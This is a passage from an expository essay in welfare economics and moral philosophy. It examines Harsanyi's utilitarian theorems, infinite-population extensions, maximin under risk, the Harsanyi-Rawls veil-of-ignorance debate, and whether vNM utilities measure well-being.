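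Applied economists usually average utilities over the actual distribution of preferences in the population. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey point out that the theorem doesn't justify this, because λ need not be related to that distribution. If people are spread evenly from 0 to 1, all three rows of the table still satisfy the theorem. When there are few policies, λ can even leave out nearly everyone. With ten policies, by Carathéodory's theorem, society's ranking always matches a weighted sum of at most nine people's utilities. This holds even if the ranking came from an even average over the whole continuum, so we can't tell from society's choices whether it counts everyone equally.

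### The long-run average

Without the regularity conditions, L may not be an integral. One example is the long-run average over infinitely many generations, which Nakamura (2025) studies in *Impartial utilitarianism on infinite utility streams* as a way of treating all generations equally. It is the limit of the average utility of the first T generations as T grows. If generation 5 has a utility of 1 and all the others have 0, the average is 1/T once T reaches 5, so the limit is 0. Generation 5 therefore has a weight of zero, and so does every other generation. But the even-numbered generations together have a mass of 1/2, and if every generation has a utility of 1, the long-run average is 1. The individual weights add up to zero even though the total mass is 1.

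Suppose that outcomes are streams of utilities, one for each generation, that stay within fixed bounds and have a long-run average. Suppose also that society ranks lotteries by the expected value of this average. This ranking satisfies the expected-utility axioms, Pareto indifference and semistrong Pareto, so both of Zhou's main results apply to it. It violates strong Pareto, because a gain to only one generation leaves the long-run average unchanged. It even violates weak Pareto, because the stream 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... is better for every generation than 0, 0, 0, ..., but both have a long-run average of 0. Nakamura therefore uses a weaker condition, under which a stream is better if every generation gains at least some fixed amount.

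No measure on the generations can represent this average. A measure must add up across separate groups even when there are infinitely many of them, so if each generation has a mass of zero, the total is zero as well. Continuity excludes this case. If the generations are placed at 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and a person is added at 0, continuity requires the generations' utilities to approach that person's utility. Their long-run average then equals that person's utility, so it is an integral with all the mass on the person at 0. If society contains only the generations, there is no such person to carry the mass.

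The long-run average also shows why we may be unable to keep L non-negative for every profile. Suppose L agrees with the average wherever the average exists, and consider the stream 1, 2, 3, and so on. This stream is at least as high everywhere as one that has 0 for the first 99 generations and 100 after that, whose average is 100. If L is non-negative, the value of 1, 2, 3, ... must therefore be at least 100. By the same argument, it must be at least as large as any other number, which is impossible. McCarthy and colleagues report that Zhou asked whether L can always be non-negative for all profiles and proved that it can under further assumptions. They use a similar argument to show that it can't in general.

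Some streams have no long-run average, even when utilities stay within fixed bounds. Suppose one good generation (utility 1) is followed by two bad ones (utility 0), then four good ones, eight bad ones and so on. The average keeps moving between about 1/3 and 2/3. We can extend L to this stream by averaging only within each bad period, which gives 0, or only within each good period, which gives 1. Both methods give the long-run average wherever it exists, and both keep L non-negative. Nakamura proves that stronger axioms limit the possible values, here to between 1/3 and 2/3.

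### When each generation has its own weight

Positive weights for individual generations can sum to one if they shrink quickly enough. Economists usually discount later generations by a constant factor δ below 1, so generation t has weight (1 − δ)δᵗ⁻¹. With δ = 0.99, the first generation has a weight of 0.01, and the generation 100 places later has about 37% of that weight. As δ approaches 1, every weight approaches zero while the total stays at one. Nakamura shows that the discounted sum then approaches the long-run average, if that average exists.

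A linear rule for bounded streams is an infinite weighted sum if the effect of changing only the generations after the nth shrinks to zero as n grows. If lotteries can also change each generation's utility separately, the weights are unique, because each weight is the social value of one more unit for that generation alone. The condition on later generations is a moral assumption as well as a technical one, because it rules out equal weights for all generations. Infinitely many equal weights add up to either zero or infinity.

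### From one distribution of weights to a set

Zhou's theorems, like Harsanyi's, assume independence, so society can't prefer a coin toss between two equally good options to either of them. Nascimento (2011), in *Zhou's aggregation theorems with multiple welfare weights*, extends Zhou's theorems to societies that prefer to randomise. The result is worst-case weighting, which uses a set of welfare-weight distributions instead of a single one, so this rule also has a foundation like Harsanyi's.

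For a finite society, we can derive such a rule from Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 theorem about uncertainty by putting people in place of states of the world. Suppose that lotteries can give people any combination of expected utilities from 0 to 1, and that society's ranking is complete, transitive and continuous. Three more axioms are needed:

- **Pareto:** both semistrong and weak Pareto hold.
- **Preference for randomisation:** if two lotteries are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.
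- **Limited independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion doesn't change their ranking, provided that the third gives everyone the same expected utility.

Society then ranks lotteries by W(p) = min {π·U(p) : π is in Π}, where Π is a set of lists of welfare weights. Preference for randomisation makes W the lowest of several weighted sums. Limited independence makes the weights in each list sum to one, and Pareto makes them non-negative. If society is always indifferent to randomising between equally good lotteries, Π contains a single list, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

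In the example of the hospital with one kidney, suppose Ann and Bob each have a utility of 1 with it and 0 without it. If Π contains every list of weights that gives each of them at least 0.3, giving the kidney to either one has a value of 0.3. A coin toss has a value of 0.5 because it gives both an expected utility of 0.5.

These axioms don't determine the size of Π. To get the whole simplex, and so rank lotteries by the lowest expected utility, we need another axiom, such as one requiring that a profile in which one person has 0 and everyone else has 1 is no better than one in which everyone has 0. Π would then include every list that puts all the weight on one person. But someone who accepts this axiom has already accepted much of maximin, so a preference for randomisation alone does little to support maximin. The rule also depends only on expected utilities, so it favours giving people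 equal chances but not equal outcomes.

Limited independence also requires more information than Harsanyi's premises do, because we need to compare utility levels between people to know whether a lottery gives everyone the same expected utility. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Collective decisions under uncertainty*, put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and then apply worst-case weighting. This makes the comparison possible without any measure of well-being, but it treats a person with little at stake the same as a person with a great deal at stake.

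### Equal treatment of infinitely many people

Zhou's theorems don't require society to treat people equally, and adding that requirement causes more trouble in an infinite society than in a finite one. Suppose that people are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and consider three profiles:

- E: everyone with an even number has 1, and everyone else has 0.
- F: the same as E, except that person 2 has 0.
- O: everyone with an odd number has 1, and everyone else has 0.

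By strong Pareto, E is better than F. But both profiles have infinitely many people at 1 and infinitely many at 0, so we can turn one into the other by rearranging who has which utility. If anonymity applies to all such rearrangements, E and F are equally good, which contradicts strong Pareto.

Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, therefore use a weaker condition. Permutation invariance requires only that rearranging people in the same way in two profiles doesn't change how the two compare. Even so, no complete ranking satisfies both this condition and strong Pareto, by an argument they credit to the philosopher Amanda Askell. Swapping each odd-numbered person with the next even-numbered one turns E into O and O into E, so neither can be better than the other. If they were equally good, O would be better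 than F, because E is. But leaving person 2 in place and swapping persons 1, 3, 5, ... with persons 4, 6, 8, ... turns O into F and F into O, so F would also be better than O, a contradiction. Any ranking that satisfies both conditions must therefore leave E and O unranked.

Goodman and Lederman then ask how complete a ranking can still be. They consider profiles with finitely many levels of utility and add a version of independence, under which averaging each of two profiles, person by person, with the same third profile preserves their ranking. There is then a single most complete ranking, which ranks x at least as high as y if only finitely many people are worse off in x and either infinitely many are better off or the gains are at least as large as the losses. This ranking agrees with the utilitarian ordering whenever finitely many people are affected. It also implies that a tiny gain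 of a fixed size to infinitely many people outweighs any losses to a billion others. This version of independence follows from premises about lotteries like Harsanyi's, so egalitarians who reject those premises have reason to reject it too.

McCarthy and colleagues describe two ways to keep more of the utilitarian sum. One is to give every generation the same infinitesimal weight, a positive number smaller than any ordinary fraction, with the weights summing to one. Society then satisfies strong Pareto, because a gain to a single generation always raises the weighted sum, but its ranking is no longer continuous. The other applies when infinitely many people could exist but each lottery gives only finitely many of them any chance of existing. If nonexistence has utility zero, each lottery's sum has only finitely many nonzero terms, so society can add up utilities in the ordinary way. The second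 approach seems the better model for many real decisions, but it excludes a future that is certain to be endless.

It is also unclear whether Zhou's theorems hold approximately when the Pareto conditions hold only approximately. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) answers this for finite societies. If society's utility never falls by more than ε when nobody is worse off, it lies within ε/2 of some weighted sum of people's utilities with non-negative weights. The proof requires a finite number of people, but Nascimento suspects that the result extends to Zhou's setting, probably with additional assumptions about the set of people's utility functions.

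## Maximin under risk and behind the veil of ignorance

Suppose a fair coin decides between the utility profiles (1, 0) and (0, 1). We can apply maximin to this lottery before or after the toss. The ex ante version takes the lower of the two people's expected utilities, which is 1/2. The ex post version finds the lowest utility in each outcome and then takes the expected value, which is 0. Each version violates one of the premises of Harsanyi's aggregation theorem.

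| Option | Expected utilities | Ex ante maximin | Ex post maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) for certain | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin: (1, 0) or (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.4) for certain | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fair coin: (1, 1) or (0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The ex ante version violates independence. It ranks (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) equally when they are certain. Under independence, we can therefore replace both possible results of the first coin toss with (0, 0), so the toss should be as good as (0, 0). But the ex ante version values the toss at 1/2 and (0, 0) at 0.

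The ex post version satisfies independence because it ranks lotteries by the expected value of a number assigned to each outcome, but it violates the Pareto conditions. It ranks (0.4, 0.4) above the first coin toss, although both people expect more from the toss. It also ranks the two coin tosses differently, although each person has an even chance of getting 1 in either toss.

No other version of maximin avoids this conflict. Suppose society ranks riskless profiles by their minimum and satisfies independence and Pareto indifference. Independence implies that the toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is as good as (0, 0), and Pareto indifference implies that it is as good as (1/2, 1/2). So (1/2, 1/2) is as good as (0, 0), which contradicts maximin. A similar argument rules out any ranking that treats (1, 0) and (0, 1) as equally good but places (1/2, 1/2) above them. Anyone who favours equality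 of vNM utilities even slightly must therefore reject one of the premises.

### Fair chances

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond argued that society should reject the independence axiom. He thought the hospital with one kidney should toss a coin between Ann and Bob instead of giving it to Ann outright, because the toss gives Bob a fair chance. He accepted the axiom for individuals, who can reasonably care only about where they end up, but thought society should also care about how it makes its choices.

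Harsanyi (1978) allows no such exception. He argues that policy decisions must follow expected-utility theory too, and that the theory needs only two postulates besides two basic axioms of probability. The first is that a lottery's value depends only on its prizes and their probabilities. The second, the sure-thing principle, implies that replacing a prize with an equally good one doesn't change the lottery's value. The coin toss therefore can't be better than giving Ann the kidney.

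A defender of independence can explain why hospitals should toss coins. If a toss spares Bob some resentment, the result when Ann wins might be (1, 0.1) rather than (1, 0), so society can prefer the toss for its consequences. This doesn't fully answer Diamond, because the toss seems fairer even if nobody finds out how the hospital chose. We could also count the unfairness itself as a harm to Bob, whether or not he knows about it. But if we may redescribe outcomes whenever someone prefers to randomise, independence no longer rules out much.

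Diamond's view has a difficulty of its own. Suppose the coin lands in Ann's favour. The hospital can now give her the kidney or toss again, and it prefers a toss to giving her the kidney outright. To avoid tossing forever, it must take into account that Bob has already had his chance. That is reasonable, but it makes the best choice depend on past risks as well as on what can still happen.

In 1992, Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal kept the Pareto principle but replaced independence with two other assumptions. The first is that if two lotteries are equally good, a 70:30 mixture of them is as good as a 30:70 mixture. The second is that society prefers to randomise between two equally good lotteries when people disagree about which is better. Social welfare is then a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. One example is U₁ + U₂ + U₁U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are Ann's and Bob's expected utilities.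 With this function, giving the kidney to either of them outright has a value of 1, a fair toss has a value of 1.25, and a 70:30 lottery has a value of 1.21, whoever has the better chance.

### Unequal results

A fair coin toss still leaves Ann or Bob with nothing. People who care about equality of results therefore tend to reject ex ante Pareto, the Pareto principle for lotteries. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several authors who reject it but accept the Pareto principle when there is no risk, including the economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve.

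Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argued in 2013 that we should choose as we would with full information. Suppose society must choose between (0.4, 0.4) for certain and the coin toss, which gives (1, 0) on heads and (0, 1) on tails. An egalitarian who knew how the coin would land would choose (0.4, 0.4) in either case, so they already know which option they would choose with full information. Ann and Bob both prefer the toss only because neither knows who will lose. Once the coin has landed, the loser will wish that society had chosen (0.4, 0.4).

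In 2010, Fleurbaey proposed a rule that is consistent with this argument. It keeps the Pareto principle for riskless outcomes and for lotteries that leave everyone equally well off whatever happens. It also requires that replacing any outcome of a lottery with an equally good one make no difference. We can then replace each outcome with an equally good profile in which everyone has the representative utility. Since the resulting lottery never creates inequality, everyone agrees on how it compares with other such lotteries. Society therefore ranks lotteries by the expected value of the representative utility.

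If the representative utility is the minimum, this is ex post maximin. *Aggregate Risk and the Pareto Principle* (Al-Najjar and Pomatto, 2018) describes a milder form that averages transformed utilities and then reverses the transformation. With the square root as the transformation, the average for (1, 0) is 1/2, and squaring that average gives a representative utility of 0.25. The coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is then worth 0.25, so it is worse than (0.4, 0.4) but better than (0.2, 0.2).

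The main reply is that such rules can make everyone's prospects worse. Ex post maximin ranks (0.01, 0.01) above the toss, although both people would much rather have a 50% chance of 1. The problem grows with the population. Suppose a drug relieves severe pain in ten million people but gives each a one-in-a-million risk of death, and all want to take it. The chance that nobody dies is only about 0.005%, so ex post maximin ranks the drug almost as if it were certain to reduce someone to the lowest level. It would ban the drug if nobody would be that badly off without it, whereas ex ante maximin would allow it.

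An egalitarian who gives the worst-off less than absolute priority could accept the drug, but would still have to forbid some risks that everyone wants to take. Full information is also a less convincing guide in this case, because if we knew who would die, we could give the drug to everyone else. I find ex ante Pareto more plausible when people understand a risk and choose it for themselves than when a government imposes it on them.

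Al-Najjar and Pomatto reject ex ante Pareto for a different reason. Suppose one policy uses a single coin toss to decide whether an entire population does well or badly, and another uses a separate toss for each person. As with shared luck and the fair draw, ex ante Pareto requires society to be indifferent between the two. An egalitarian might prefer the single toss, but a government might prefer separate tosses because they make it almost certain that about half the population will do well, while the single toss could leave everyone badly off.

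To allow for this concern, Al-Najjar and Pomatto require respect for unanimity only when people's risks are independent of one another. They add a stricter version of this condition and a form of anonymity, and society then ranks lotteries by the expected value of φ(average utility), where φ is an increasing function. If φ is the square root, the separate tosses have a value of about 0.71, because average utility is almost certain to be 1/2, and the single toss has a value of 0.5. Ex post maximin reverses this ranking, giving the separate tosses a value of almost 0 and the single toss a value of 1/2. Without risk, Al-Najjar and Pomatto's rule agrees with the utilitarian ordering, which gives the worst-off no priority, so giving up ex ante Pareto doesn't automatically lead to egalitarianism.

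### The impartial observer

Harsanyi also reached utilitarianism by treating a society as a lottery over whose place one will take. In his example, someone prefers capitalism because they are wealthy under it and would be a minor official under socialism. This is a personal preference, but it would be a moral judgement if they chose as though they had an equal chance of being anyone in either system. Harsanyi developed the idea in 1953, 1955 and 1977, and Fleurbaey and colleagues note that the economist William Vickrey had suggested something similar in 1945.

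The theorem concerns an imaginary observer who ranks "extended lotteries". These determine both what happens in society and whose place the observer takes, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Its premises are:

1. Each person's preferences over ordinary lotteries satisfy the expected-utility axioms.
2. The observer's preferences over extended lotteries satisfy them too.
3. If the observer is certain to take a particular person's place, the observer ranks lotteries as that person does. Harsanyi called this the principle of acceptance.
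4. Society ranks lotteries as the observer would with an equal chance of taking each person's place.

The fruit example shows how these premises lead to an average. Ann and Bob each have a utility scale that runs from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. Ann's utility from an apple is 0.5, and Bob's from a strawberry is 0.75. The observer has to place the ends of both scales on a single scale. Suppose the observer assigns a utility of 1 to being Ann with a banana, 0.4 to being Ann with a coconut, 0.8 to being Bob with a banana, and 0 to being Bob with a coconut.

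Ann is indifferent between an apple and an even chance of a banana or a coconut. By the principle of acceptance, the observer is also indifferent between them when certain to be Ann, so being Ann with an apple has a utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Similarly, being Bob with a strawberry has a utility of 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.6. With an even chance of being either, the observer's expected utility is 0.65, the average of the two.

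Unlike the aggregation theorem, this argument gives everyone equal weight, but only on the observer's scale. On the original scales, the observer's expected utility is 0.3 times Ann's utility plus 0.4 times Bob's plus a constant of 0.2. Bob's utility has a larger weight because the observer thinks the difference between a coconut and a banana matters more to Bob than to Ann.

The argument therefore depends on how the observer compares lives. Harsanyi thought such comparisons had a factual basis because the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences. If I had your biological inheritance and life history, I would presumably have your utility function. Comparing your utility with mine then means comparing my present utility with the utility I would have in your place. We often lack the information to do this accurately, but Harsanyi pointed out that we make such comparisons whenever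 we decide which friend needs our help more.

In *The impartial observer theorem of social ethics*, Mongin (2001) questions whether all observers would compare lives in the same way. If they don't, each has a different weighted sum, and the theorem doesn't identify a single social ranking. Suppose a second observer assigns a utility of 0.5, instead of 0.8, to being Bob with a banana. The weights become 0.3 for Ann and 0.25 for Bob, so Ann's utility now counts for more than Bob's. Both observers are impartial in that they assume an equal chance of being Ann or Bob.

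The theorem is also open to Diamond's objection. The observer has an even chance of being the person who gets the kidney whether the hospital gives it to Ann or tosses a coin. The observer is therefore indifferent between the two policies, and the hospital must be too.

### Why Rawls refused to use probabilities

In Rawls's original position, too, people choose principles for their society's basic institutions from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own class, talents or aims in life. Rawls describes several parties reaching an agreement, but Fleurbaey and colleagues observe that we can treat this as one person's choice, because the parties all have the same information and objectives. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls nevertheless argued that the parties would reject average utility.

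One reason is that the parties have no evidence about their chances of ending up in any particular position. Rawls accepted that equal probabilities would be reasonable if they had to assign some. But he thought they shouldn't base such an important choice on probabilities they had no evidence for, partly because they would have to justify the choice to others, including their descendants.

Rawls considered maximin a reasonable rule when we have little basis for estimating probabilities, we care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the alternatives could have intolerable outcomes. He thought the original position met all three conditions. His principles would guarantee everyone basic liberties and an adequate share of social goods, whereas a society that maximised average utility might sacrifice some people's freedom for the benefit of others.

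Suppose one society gives ten people a utility of 10 each, and another gives nine people 13 and enslaves the tenth, who has 0. The averages are 10 and 11.7, so an observer with an equal chance of being anyone prefers the second. Rawls's parties would refuse the risk. But Harsanyi could reply that if slavery is intolerable, 0 is too high a utility for the enslaved person. If it is −50, the second society's average falls to 6.7, and the observer also prefers the first. Harsanyi argued more generally that maximin gives reasonable results only when it leads to roughly the same choices as expected utility.

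Rawls also objected that vNM utilities reflect people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi answered that these utilities show how much people care about different goals. If someone pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, Harsanyi takes this as evidence that winning $1,000 matters at least a thousand times as much to them as losing $5. His argument assumes that people don't like or dislike risk for its own sake.

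### Whether anyone can avoid probabilities

Harsanyi thought that Rawls's parties could not avoid using probabilities. Suppose someone offers us a choice between two free bets, one that pays $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. It would be foolish to refuse both. If we choose the first, we act as though the candidate's chance of winning is at least 1/2, and if we choose the second, as though it is at most 1/2. Harsanyi concluded that a person who follows maximin acts as though the worst possibility were certain or nearly so, which nobody has any reason to believe.

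This conclusion follows only if we accept the axioms of expected utility. Someone might be indifferent between the two election bets but prefer a $100 bet on a fair coin to either of them. No single probability explains these preferences, since the candidate's chances of winning and losing would both have to be below 1/2. No single probability explains maximin preferences either. Maximin ranks (1/2, 1/2) above both (1, 0) and (0, 1), but whatever probability the chooser assigns to being person 1, at least one of the unequal profiles has an expected utility of 1/2 or more. The maximin chooser evaluates (1, 0) as if certain to be person 2 and (0, 1) as if certain to be person 1. Harsanyi can call this irrational, but it isn't a mistaken belief about one's chances.

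His argument about justifying the choice to one's descendants was stronger. If society withholds a life-saving treatment from someone to give a small benefit to a person who is worse off, the person denied treatment also has a complaint. Equal chances are easier to defend to both, because they give everyone's interests the same initial weight. Harsanyi noted that we could adopt equal chances as a moral principle without claiming anything about what a person in the original position should believe.

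### Harsanyi's counterexamples

Harsanyi also attacked maximin as a rule for everyday choices, arguing that a person who always followed it could never risk crossing a street. In his example, you can have a dull, badly paid job in New York or an excellent one in Chicago, but you have to fly to Chicago. Suppose the New York job has a utility of 10, the Chicago job 100 and death 0, and the risk of a fatal crash is one in a million. The expected utility of going to Chicago is 99.9999. Under maximin you would stay in New York, even if the risk were a thousand times smaller, because the worst outcome there is 10 and the worst outcome of going to Chicago is 0.

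Harsanyi's moral examples are less one-sided. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic to treat only one of two patients with pneumonia. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. In another, society can either teach advanced mathematics to a gifted student or give a severely disabled person training that would bring only a minor improvement. Maximin favours the cancer patient and the disabled person, while Harsanyi thought both utilitarianism and common sense favour the healthier patient and the gifted student. The antibiotic example is convincing because the healthier patient would gain so much more. In the education example, many people would hesitate to spend the money on the student, who already has more opportunities, even if the student would enjoy the result more.

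In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls accepted that his view gives priority to the worst-off in this way, and connected it to Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and not merely as means. Harsanyi replied that withholding a resource from someone who had no prior right to it doesn't use that person as a means. If it did, withholding it from someone with a much greater need would be an even clearer violation.

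Rawls answered the counterexamples in 1974 by calling maximin "a macro not a micro principle", meaning that it applies to basic institutions, not to how a doctor treats patients. Harsanyi called this defence inept, because the examples are easy to enlarge. A health service, for instance, has to decide for hundreds of thousands of patients whether priority should go to the sickest or to those who would benefit most. Harsanyi asked what number of people could mark the boundary between two sets of moral principles.

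Harsanyi was right that size alone can't matter. But Rawls can reply that the basic structure differs in kind from a hospital, because people can't easily leave it and it shapes their entire lives. This reply supports a special principle for institutions, but not the maximin ordering, which has to rank the doctor's options too.

Rawls came to rely less on choice under uncertainty. In 1974, he also argued that people can more easily tell whether institutions satisfy maximin than whether they maximise average utility, and that the parties should choose only principles they could honour in any position. A person at the bottom of a utilitarian society might have to accept a worse life so that others who already have more can gain, which Rawls thought was too much to ask.

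In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), Rawls used the maximin rule only to compare his principles as a whole with average utility, where basic liberties are at stake. He defended the difference principle itself by comparing it with a view that protects the same liberties, guarantees a social minimum and otherwise maximises average utility. In this second comparison he appealed to reciprocity, the idea that the better-off should not gain at the expense of the worse-off.

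These arguments don't depend on an extreme aversion to risk, so the Chicago example doesn't refute them. But the patient who dies without the antibiotic would also find it hard to accept the principle for withholding it. Reciprocity gives the worse-off a special claim, but it doesn't follow that this claim must outweigh every loss to others.

### Welfare weights as chances

In this dispute, welfare weights can also be read as probabilities. If πᵢ is the probability of taking person i's place in a society with profile x, the weighted sum π·x is the expected utility of living in that society.

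| Welfare weights | What the chooser knows | Value of (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Certain to be person 1 | 1 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | More likely to be person 1 | 0.7 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | Equally likely to be either person | 1/2 |
| All of Δ, taking the lowest sum | Nothing about the probabilities, and assumes the worst | 0 |

The weights can be read as the chooser's probabilities of being each person, and they sum to one because the chooser will be exactly one of these people. Equal weights represent equal chances and give Harsanyi's average. The whole simplex Δ represents complete ignorance, because it contains every possible list of probabilities. If the chooser judges each profile by the list that gives it the lowest expected utility, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's model of uncertainty, the result is maximin.

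Complete ignorance doesn't by itself require us to assume the worst. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four well-known rules for choosing without probabilities. Laplace's rule treats all possibilities as equally likely, and Wald's is maximin. Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of the best and worst results, here with equal weights. Savage's rule minimises the largest regret, which is the gap between what a person gets and the most that any option would have given them. The table applies all four rules to the profiles A = (5, 5, 5), B = (3, 6, 12) and C = (3, 3, 20).

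| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace: average | 5 | 7 | 8.67 | C |
| Wald: lowest utility | 5 | 3 | 3 | A |
| Hurwicz: average of best and worst | 5 | 7.5 | 11.5 | C |
| Savage: largest regret | 15 | 8 | 3 | C |

Someone who chose A would regret it most if they turned out to be person 3, who has 5 in A and 20 in C. Hurwicz's rule favours A only if the worst result has a weight above 15/17, or about 0.88. So Rawls could not derive maximin from ignorance alone. He needed the other two features of the original position, or the later arguments that don't involve risk.

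### Between equal chances and the worst case

In *The ignorant observer*, Gajdos and Kandil (2007) build a model that includes both Harsanyi's average and maximin. They separate two questions that are conflated in the original dispute: how a rational person should choose with incomplete information, and how much information an impartial person should have. They argue that only the second is a moral question.

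Their observer knows a set of lists, each giving possible probabilities of taking each person's place. The set may contain a single list, every list in Δ or something in between. With some further axioms, the observer's value for an option is θ times its lowest expected utility over the set plus (1 − θ) times its expected utility at the centre of the set, where θ is from 0 to 1. Suppose the observer knows only that the chance of being Ann is between 0.3 and 0.6. If Ann gets the kidney, the lowest expected utility is 0.3 and the central one is 0.45, so with θ = 1/2 the value is 0.375.

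Gajdos and Kandil represent impartiality as complete ignorance, so the set is all of Δ, and its centre is the list of equal probabilities. The rule then becomes the mixture of the average and the minimum that Bossert and Kamaga derived from axioms about inequality, applied to people's expected utilities and with θ in place of ρ. Here, though, θ measures how strongly the observer dislikes not knowing the probabilities. The rule is Harsanyi's when θ is 0, which means the observer is neutral, and maximin when θ is 1.

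Gajdos and Kandil reject both extreme values of θ. With θ = 1, the observer is indifferent between taking a random place in a society, without knowing the probabilities, and being its worst-off member for certain. This seems far too pessimistic in a society where one person has 0 and a million have 1. With θ = 0, the observer is indifferent between giving Ann the kidney and tossing a coin, which is the indifference Diamond objected to. For any θ above 0, the toss is better, because its value is 1/2 and that of giving Ann the kidney is (1 − θ)/2.

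The compromise only partly answers Diamond's objection. Suppose Cara also needs a kidney but can't receive this one, so she has 0 whatever happens. Giving the kidney to Ann leads to utilities of (1, 0, 0), and a coin toss between Ann and Bob leads to expected utilities of (1/2, 1/2, 0). Both have a minimum of 0 and an average of 1/3, so the observer is indifferent for every θ. Gajdos and Kandil admit that Diamond's objection still applies here. One of their axioms implies that randomising doesn't help when the same person is worst off in both options.

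Simon Grant, Atsushi Kajii, Ben Polak and Zvi Safra proposed another solution in 2006, which Gajdos and Kandil consider a deeper answer to Diamond. Their solution treats a chance of being Ann or Bob differently from a chance that either of them gets the kidney. The observer transforms each person's expected utility and then takes the average. If the transformation is the square root, giving Ann the kidney in the example with Cara has a value of 1/3 and the coin toss has a value of about 0.47, so the toss is better even though Cara gets nothing. But this observer has definite probabilities of being each person, so the model can't represent Rawls's refusal to use them.

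Gajdos and Kandil's formula uses only expected utilities, so it favours equal chances but not equal results. It also scales each person's utility from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best. Like relative maximin, this can hide a disability. Gajdos and Kandil suggest including a possible situation in which the disabled person isn't disabled, but there may be no such situation.

They conclude that impartiality alone can't decide between Harsanyi and Rawls, since every value of θ is compatible with complete ignorance. Moehler (2018) similarly interprets the dispute over equal probabilities as a moral one. On this reading, Rawls rejected them to protect the separateness of persons, and Harsanyi accepted them out of a utilitarian commitment to the interest of society as a whole. I think this is right, and it makes θ a strange basis for social policy. The priority a disabled person gets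 over a healthy one shouldn't depend on how much an imaginary observer dislikes uncertainty. We can use the veil of ignorance to ensure that nobody favours their own position, but we have to defend the amount of priority by looking at what people would gain and lose.

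## Whether the theorem establishes utilitarianism, and what the weights mean

By Harsanyi's theorem, society maximises a weighted sum of people's vNM utilities. Utilitarians believe society should maximise the sum of people's well-being. The two agree only if vNM utility measures well-being and everyone has equal weight, and the theorem's premises don't guarantee either condition.

### The objection from Sen and Weymark

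A person's vNM utilities represent their preferences over lotteries. Sen agreed that these numbers help predict choices under uncertainty, but he saw no reason to use them whenever we discuss how well off people are. In 1977 he wrote that Harsanyi's theorem does not yield "utilitarianism as such – only linearity".

Suppose that we can measure well-being without using lotteries, and that everyone's vNM utility is the same function of their own well-being w. The table shows three possibilities for this function, with equal weights for two people.

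| vNM utility | Sum at (5, 5) | Sum at (10, 0) | What a coin toss between 10 and 0 is worth to one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2w + 3 | 26 | 26 | 5 for certain |
| √w | 4.47 | 3.16 | 2.5 for certain |
| w² | 50 | 100 | 7.07 for certain |

Total well-being is 10 in both profiles, so a utilitarian ranks them equally. The sum of vNM utilities ranks them equally only in the first row. In the second row it ranks (5, 5) higher, which fits prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. In the third row it ranks the unequal profile higher. All three rows satisfy Harsanyi's premises.

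The last column also describes society's attitude to inequality. With the square root, for example, (10, 0) is as good as (2.5, 2.5). Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider it significant in itself that, under Harsanyi's premises, a society is as averse to inequality in well-being as its members should be to risks to their own well-being.

In a related argument from 1991, the economist John Weymark concluded that we should attach no significance to the straight-line form of Harsanyi's formula, because it depends on our decision to use vNM utilities. The expected-utility axioms concern only how people rank lotteries, and we can represent the same rankings with other numbers. If we square everyone's expected utility (assuming none is negative), each person's ranking stays the same, but society now maximises a weighted sum of the square roots of the new numbers.

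### Measuring well-being by lotteries

Harsanyi replied in 1977 that Sen's proposal was a "camouflage operation". He argued that a society satisfying the premises would maximise a weighted sum of vNM utilities whatever those utilities were called, so Sen was only refusing to call them welfare. Harsanyi was right that the choice of words doesn't affect what such a society does. But Sen was asking whether a utilitarian would do the same, and in the square-root case a utilitarian would not.

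Harsanyi also believed that vNM utilities measure how much importance a person attaches to each outcome. Mongin notes that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa already warned against this inference in their 1957 game theory textbook, and that most of the evidence goes against it. When people report directly how strongly they prefer one thing to another, their answers tend not to match their vNM utilities. Someone might refuse a gamble between 10 and 0 units of well-being because they dislike uncertainty, even if the second five units matter to them as much as the first five.

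The philosopher John Broome identified the missing assumption, which he called Bernoulli's hypothesis. It is that one lottery is at least as good for a person as another exactly when it gives them at least as much expected well-being. If it holds, expected well-being and expected vNM utility rank lotteries in the same way, so well-being and vNM utility can differ only in their unit and zero. Only the first row of the table then applies, and society maximises a weighted sum of well-being.

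The hypothesis is hard to believe as a claim about an independent quantity, because it implies that a coin toss that either doubles your well-being or reduces it to zero is exactly as good for you as keeping what you have. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect argument for it. If society is also impartial, everyone's vNM utility must depend on well-being in the same way, so there is only one correct attitude to risk, and risk neutrality stands out because it is symmetrical. This argument is weak, because a moderate aversion to risk could just as easily be the correct attitude for everyone, and it seems more plausible.

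Broome also uses the hypothesis as a definition. Perhaps we can tell which of two lives is better for someone but have no clear idea how much better. We could then stipulate that an apple lies halfway between a coconut and a banana in well-being for Ann if it is exactly as good for her as a coin toss between the other two, much as we use a balance to define equal weights.

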